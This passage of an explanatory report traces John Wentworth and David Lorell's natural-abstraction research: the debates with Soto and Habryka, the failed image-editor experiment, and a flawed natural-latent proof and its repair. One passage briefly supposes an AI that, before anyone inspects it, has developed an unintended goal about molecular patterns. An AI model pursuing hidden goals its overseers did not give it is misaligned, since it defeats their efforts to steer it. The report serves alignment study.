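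### Whether human values are among those concepts

The doubt about whether justice is as natural a concept as a tree applies to human values in general. One reason is that which concepts are useful may depend on what an agent wants. Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, put this to Wentworth using the example of a gas. Pressure is useful to people because they care about large-scale patterns, but Soto asked whether it would be useful to someone who cared only about the position of one particle.

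Wentworth thought pressure, temperature and volume would still be the right summary. The particles soon become unpredictable, like the balls in the closed box, and those three quantities contain almost everything from ordinary measurements that helps to predict where a particle will be. Soto objected that the pressure gives no information about where a particular particle is. Wentworth replied that an observer cannot simply choose what to track, because its observations limit what it can distinguish. But he agreed that observers with different senses could have different natural abstractions.

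Soto then asked why this did not threaten the plan to retarget the search, since by the time anyone looked inside an AI, it might have developed a goal about tiny molecular patterns, and its concepts might have changed to suit that goal. Wentworth compared the AI to someone playing a game who doesn't learn how to win until late in the game. Such a player does best by gathering resources and information that would help with many possible goals, the same idea as in his regulator theorem. He expected any dangerous AI to be general in this way, able to learn almost any natural abstraction when it needed to, and probably already tracking the most widely useful ones, including general facts about people.

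Soto found this reasonable but wanted more quantitative arguments. The answer also covers only part of what retargeting requires, because an AI that could learn a concept if necessary may not have learned it yet, and people can point the search only at something they can express in concepts the AI already has.

Commenters on *The Plan − 2025 Update* doubted that the relevant concepts were natural for an AI. One suggested that love, humour and probably consciousness depend on how human minds work, as does the way people's values change as they learn and reflect, so copying their present concepts would not be enough. The commenter thought people would have to point the AI at something indirect, such as what humanity would want after learning and thinking much more, and doubted that an AI would form such a concept without being taught it. Another commenter added that having a concept of human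 values is different from being able to point at it, which good outcomes require. Wentworth's earlier suggestion of aiming at the user's intention avoids some of this difficulty, but the outcome would then depend on what the user intends.

Another objection was that a mind may not hold its goal in any single place. People's values seem to be spread across habits, drives, principles and relationships. The commenter who raised this imagined someone living comfortably on a desert island for 50 years, and asked whether a small change to that person's brain at the start could make them spend much of the time on one particular problem in number theory. The person would eventually ask why they were working on it. Removing their ability to ask such questions might also remove the open-ended curiosity they would need to solve it.

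Another commenter replied that people can easily imagine having different goals and can plan for them almost as well as for their own. General problem-solvers also work by turning hard problems into easier ones, so the process they use must be easy to apply to new problems. Someone who could intervene in that process might be able to redirect the whole agent.

The first commenter accepted that this could work for about ten minutes, but was not convinced that it would last. After several hours of thinking about the island, the commenter became somewhat more optimistic about redirecting a mind towards a well-defined research problem over a long period. The commenter still thought it would be harder to redirect an AI towards human values, because they would be a stranger goal for it and the change would have to last however much the AI developed.

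## Products or publication as a check on the theory

Habryka's last questions were about method. He did not see why Wentworth should build products, which take a long time, before writing up the proofs he already had. He also asked how a product would lead to anything good. It might only improve Wentworth's own understanding, or it might give other people a striking demonstration to copy and scale up.

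### The two cases

Wentworth answered in *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* that he had already tried publishing. He had written up a great deal over several years, but almost no one had usefully built on the technical work. He thought the latest results were more likely to attract others, but didn't know how much more likely. He also worried that the work would be dangerous to share in exactly the cases where it was most useful. A theory that lets people find and change the concepts inside an AI might also help a company build a more powerful one.

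Wentworth hoped that products would give a more useful signal than other people's comments. He and Lorell did not plan anything polished, because if their theory was as good as they believed, even a crude program should do things that nobody else's could. Habryka asked if they meant something like the web apps that Chris Olah's team at Anthropic releases with its research on neural networks, or a start-up that would make a lot of money. They meant something in between. They thought revenue would be very useful feedback, but they did not want to reorganise their lives around a company.

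Habryka replied that publishing not only attracts collaborators but also makes an author's own beliefs more reliable. He thought people in this field rarely arrive at well-founded beliefs without arguing for them in public. Wentworth agreed in principle, but said fewer than half a dozen people had ever usefully identified technical problems in his work. He said writing things up often exposed problems too, but thought he could get that benefit in other ways. Habryka thought six people was a decent number, and wasn't sure that quantum mechanics or relativity had needed more.

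The comparison with physics helps Habryka less than it seems to, because physicists also had experiments. A critic can find a false step in a proof but may be unable to tell whether its assumptions describe a real neural network. Paying users know whether an image editor does what they want, but that doesn't settle whether the theory behind it is right, since a good editor might succeed because of clever programming and a bad one might fail because of a bug.

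One reader, who had worked at a start-up, had found it difficult to build products while doing science, and would have been more optimistic if one person on the project had experience of both. The same reader asked how Wentworth and Lorell would win customers' trust without revealing the ideas they wanted to keep private. A product might, however, have satisfied the reader who complained that the work had not been applied to any real AI system. That reader wanted to see the work used to identify the abstractions in a language model such as GPT-2 or LLaMA.

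Another commenter was surprised that Habryka was pressing a reluctant Wentworth to publish, since Habryka worries about people publishing things they shouldn't. The commenter thought doing things nobody else could do was already a demanding test, and wanted funders to allow "deep, private work". The other reader had a similar objection, that researchers should not have to justify themselves to earn a living. Wentworth replied that the exchange about feedback was "about epistemics, not a negotiation over preconditions of funding". He said he and Lorell needed outside signals to make sure they had not lost contact with reality.

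### What publication had produced by 2023

Two outside reviews in March 2023 had already shown what publishing could bring. One of them, a critique by Chan, Lang and Jenner, contributed useful formal proofs, although these made existing results more rigorous rather than adding new ones.

Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed some of Wentworth's research in the same month and described an error he had found in a claim about markets. The error became clear when Soares restated the claim as simply as he could. In his version, a market of two people, Alice and Bob, would accept neither of two baskets of goods from an alien. Soares's more abstract objections had failed to get through the first few times, but Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation once he heard the simple version.

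*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* is Soares's retelling of an exchange that began in a public debate between Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and continued between Wentworth and Soares the next morning. Wentworth said that the retelling did not importantly misrepresent his views at any point. Soares had not seen anyone else restate Wentworth's claims in this way, and thought too few people in the field did such work. Making a claim in public was therefore not enough to expose the error, because someone also had to work out exactly what the claim meant.

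### The grant

In January 2024, the LTFF awarded Wentworth $200,000 for a year's work, nearly six times its 2021 grant. *May 2023 to March 2024*, the fund's payout report (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), gives an acceptance rate of about 19 percent for those eleven months. The fund's bar for grants peaked around September 2023, the month before the dialogue, then fell as donations came in. By the time of the report, it was roughly back to its early 2023 level.

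In the fund's payout report, Zhang and colleagues list the purpose of the grant as research into natural abstractions, with products as a "feedback mechanism" between theory and practice. Wentworth planned to eventually apply the results to redirecting an AI's internal planning, among other things. Applicants usually wrote these descriptions themselves, so this one doesn't mean that the fund's managers agreed with him about publishing. The report's nine authors included Habryka and Lawrence Chan, one of the three critics from March 2023.

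In the same period, the fund gave Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 to move in the opposite direction and turn their LessWrong research on steering language models into academic papers, with help from outside writers. The managers thought academic criticism would make alignment research more rigorous and outside writers would save the researchers time. But they also worried that better steering could make AI more commercially attractive and so speed up the development of more capable systems. A successful product based on natural latents could have the same effect, so Wentworth's worry about dangerous knowledge applies to products as well as papers.

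### The image editor

Wentworth and Lorell already had ways of testing their ideas without products or outside critics. According to *The Plan* (2023), they spent most of their time talking through difficult cases. One such case was a solid object that a simulation can represent either as connected particles or as a grid of cells that light up wherever the object is. The theory should identify the same object in both. When an idea seemed workable, they programmed a small test, which usually took days. One of their test systems was the Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off.

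In late 2023 Wentworth and Lorell moved on to Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Natural latents had largely solved what Wentworth saw as the biggest problem with his earlier mathematics, its poor handling of approximation, and he thought it was time to try the theory in practice. They planned an image editor that would let people change natural latents inside the generator. Similar tools existed, but they hoped natural latents would match human concepts better, so that someone could, for instance, move one person's head naturally.

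Wentworth and Lorell expected that getting a theory to work in practice would normally take many rounds of trial and error. They tried to save time by choosing the easiest and crudest method at every step, hoping it would either work or teach them something. After three to four months, the editor did not work very well and they had learned little from it. By the end of 2024, they considered the project "a pretty major mistake".

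An earlier experiment on a small network trained on handwritten digits had worked about as well, but Wentworth had judged it by a lower standard. He was then satisfied if an edit moved anything in a natural way.

The editor never reached paying users, so it did not test Wentworth's claim that they give a better signal, though it did confirm Habryka's concern about time. The failure was also hard to learn from, because the theory might have been wrong or the methods might have been too crude to find the latents it described.

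Wentworth and Lorell then spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. Success could have led to a far more efficient simulator, but they got no notable results. A reader reminded Wentworth of his warning two years earlier that a theory may be losing touch with reality if it advances faster than expected while practice goes more slowly. Wentworth replied that practice had been about as hard as he expected. He worried more that findings about today's networks would not be relevant to future ones.

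By the time of the dialogue, Wentworth had largely given up hope that alignment researchers would soon agree on shared foundations and make faster progress. He and Lorell planned to do more of the work themselves, which weakened one reason to publish but made outside checks on their reasoning more important.

### An error in a published proof

In September 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published the paper with their error bounds for natural latents. Two weeks earlier, they had posted a separate proof, which they expected to support almost all their later work on the subject.

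The proof was about a weaker kind of redundancy. Suppose a mirror fogs up and a person gets goose pimples at roughly the same temperature. Someone who can see whether the mirror is foggy learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, but still does not know the exact temperature. Wentworth and Lorell call the temperature in this case a *stochastic* natural latent. A *deterministic* natural latent is one that either observation alone almost determines, such as whether the temperature is in the range that causes fog.

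Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, but the bounds in the 2025 paper apply to deterministic ones. Wentworth and Lorell therefore wanted to prove that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one with errors of a similar size also exists. In April 2025 they offered a $500 bounty for a proof, and they spent most of the next four months on the problem before posting their own.

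One step of the argument, which appeared in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), replaces the latent with a random draw that depends on only one part of the observables. Once that part is known, the other part gives no further information about the new latent. Wentworth and Lorell also had to show that this remained nearly true with the two parts swapped. They argued that if the original redundancy errors were at most ε, the new error was at most 9ε. Three distances of at most √ε each add up to at most 3√ε, and squaring that gives 9ε.

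This geometry works only as an approximation for very similar distributions, so they first shrank the errors by making the latent blank nearly all the time. But the approximation needs the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities to be close to 1, and shrinking doesn't change that ratio. If two distributions give an outcome probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, shrinking both a thousandfold gives 0.0002 and 0.0001. The difference is now tiny, but the first probability is still twice the second.

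Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found the flaw in October 2025. They had been studying the proof in a project with Dovetail, a research group, to get experience with this kind of mathematics. They wrote in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they took about 20 hours to find the flaw and several more days to understand and verify it. They had a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold, and later found one in which it could grow without limit.

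Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples in their own tests but dismissed them as numerical error. One of the two critics had also assumed numerical error and spent a full day looking for a bug. In the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell soon estimated a more than 80 percent chance that the flaw was fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory."

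This episode strongly supports Habryka's case for publishing. Two careful readers were enough to find an error that the authors had missed after months of work. A product would probably not have revealed the problem, because the counterexamples put nearly all the probability on a single outcome. For the same reason, the error may have mattered less for practical uses than for the proof.

On 31 October, Lorell published a repaired version of the resampling step that measures error differently. The original used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can become very large if one distribution gives almost no probability to an outcome that is likely under the other. The new version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds one bit. Its square root behaves like an ordinary distance, in that a detour is never shorter than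 the direct route, so errors from several steps can be combined. Each error of the new latent is then at most five times the sum of the three original errors. Lorell was unsure whether the rest of the theory should switch to this measure.

The repair did not fix the larger proof, but there were signs that the proof's conclusion was true. Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, pointed out that two crude deterministic latents are always available. One is a copy of either part of the observables, and its only error is the uncertainty that remains about that part when the other is known. The other is a constant, and its only error is the information the two parts share. For the two people whose copies of a random bit nearly always match, copying gives an error of about 0.045 bits and a constant gives 0.955. In numerical tests, the best deterministic latent never seemed to have more than twice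 the total error of the best stochastic one.

### Progress by 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2025, Wentworth and Lorell wrote in *The Plan* (2025) that natural latents were a "major foothold" on understanding natural abstraction, and arguably the only rigorous one so far on the core problem. Their main task was now to find the next foothold, and they did not know what it would look like. They planned to get feedback by checking their mathematics against ordinary physical systems.

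Natural latents help identify what information passes between distant parts of a system, but are much less help in working out how to represent it. For example, they might identify pressure, volume and temperature as the right quantities for describing a gas without giving the law that relates them. Wentworth and Lorell also did not know how to work back efficiently from such a summary to a realistic arrangement of molecules in one small region.

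One reader thought Wentworth and Lorell had moved too quickly from a few examples to a general theory, and doubted that natural latents were much progress towards understanding human concepts. Another guessed that at least 10,000 people in history had contributed as much to the understanding of concepts, but admitted giving few arguments for this view.

Wentworth and Lorell never managed to repair the invalid step in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. A new proof appeared on 11 August 2026, almost exactly a year after the original. It restored the result they had hoped to build on but did not provide the next step.
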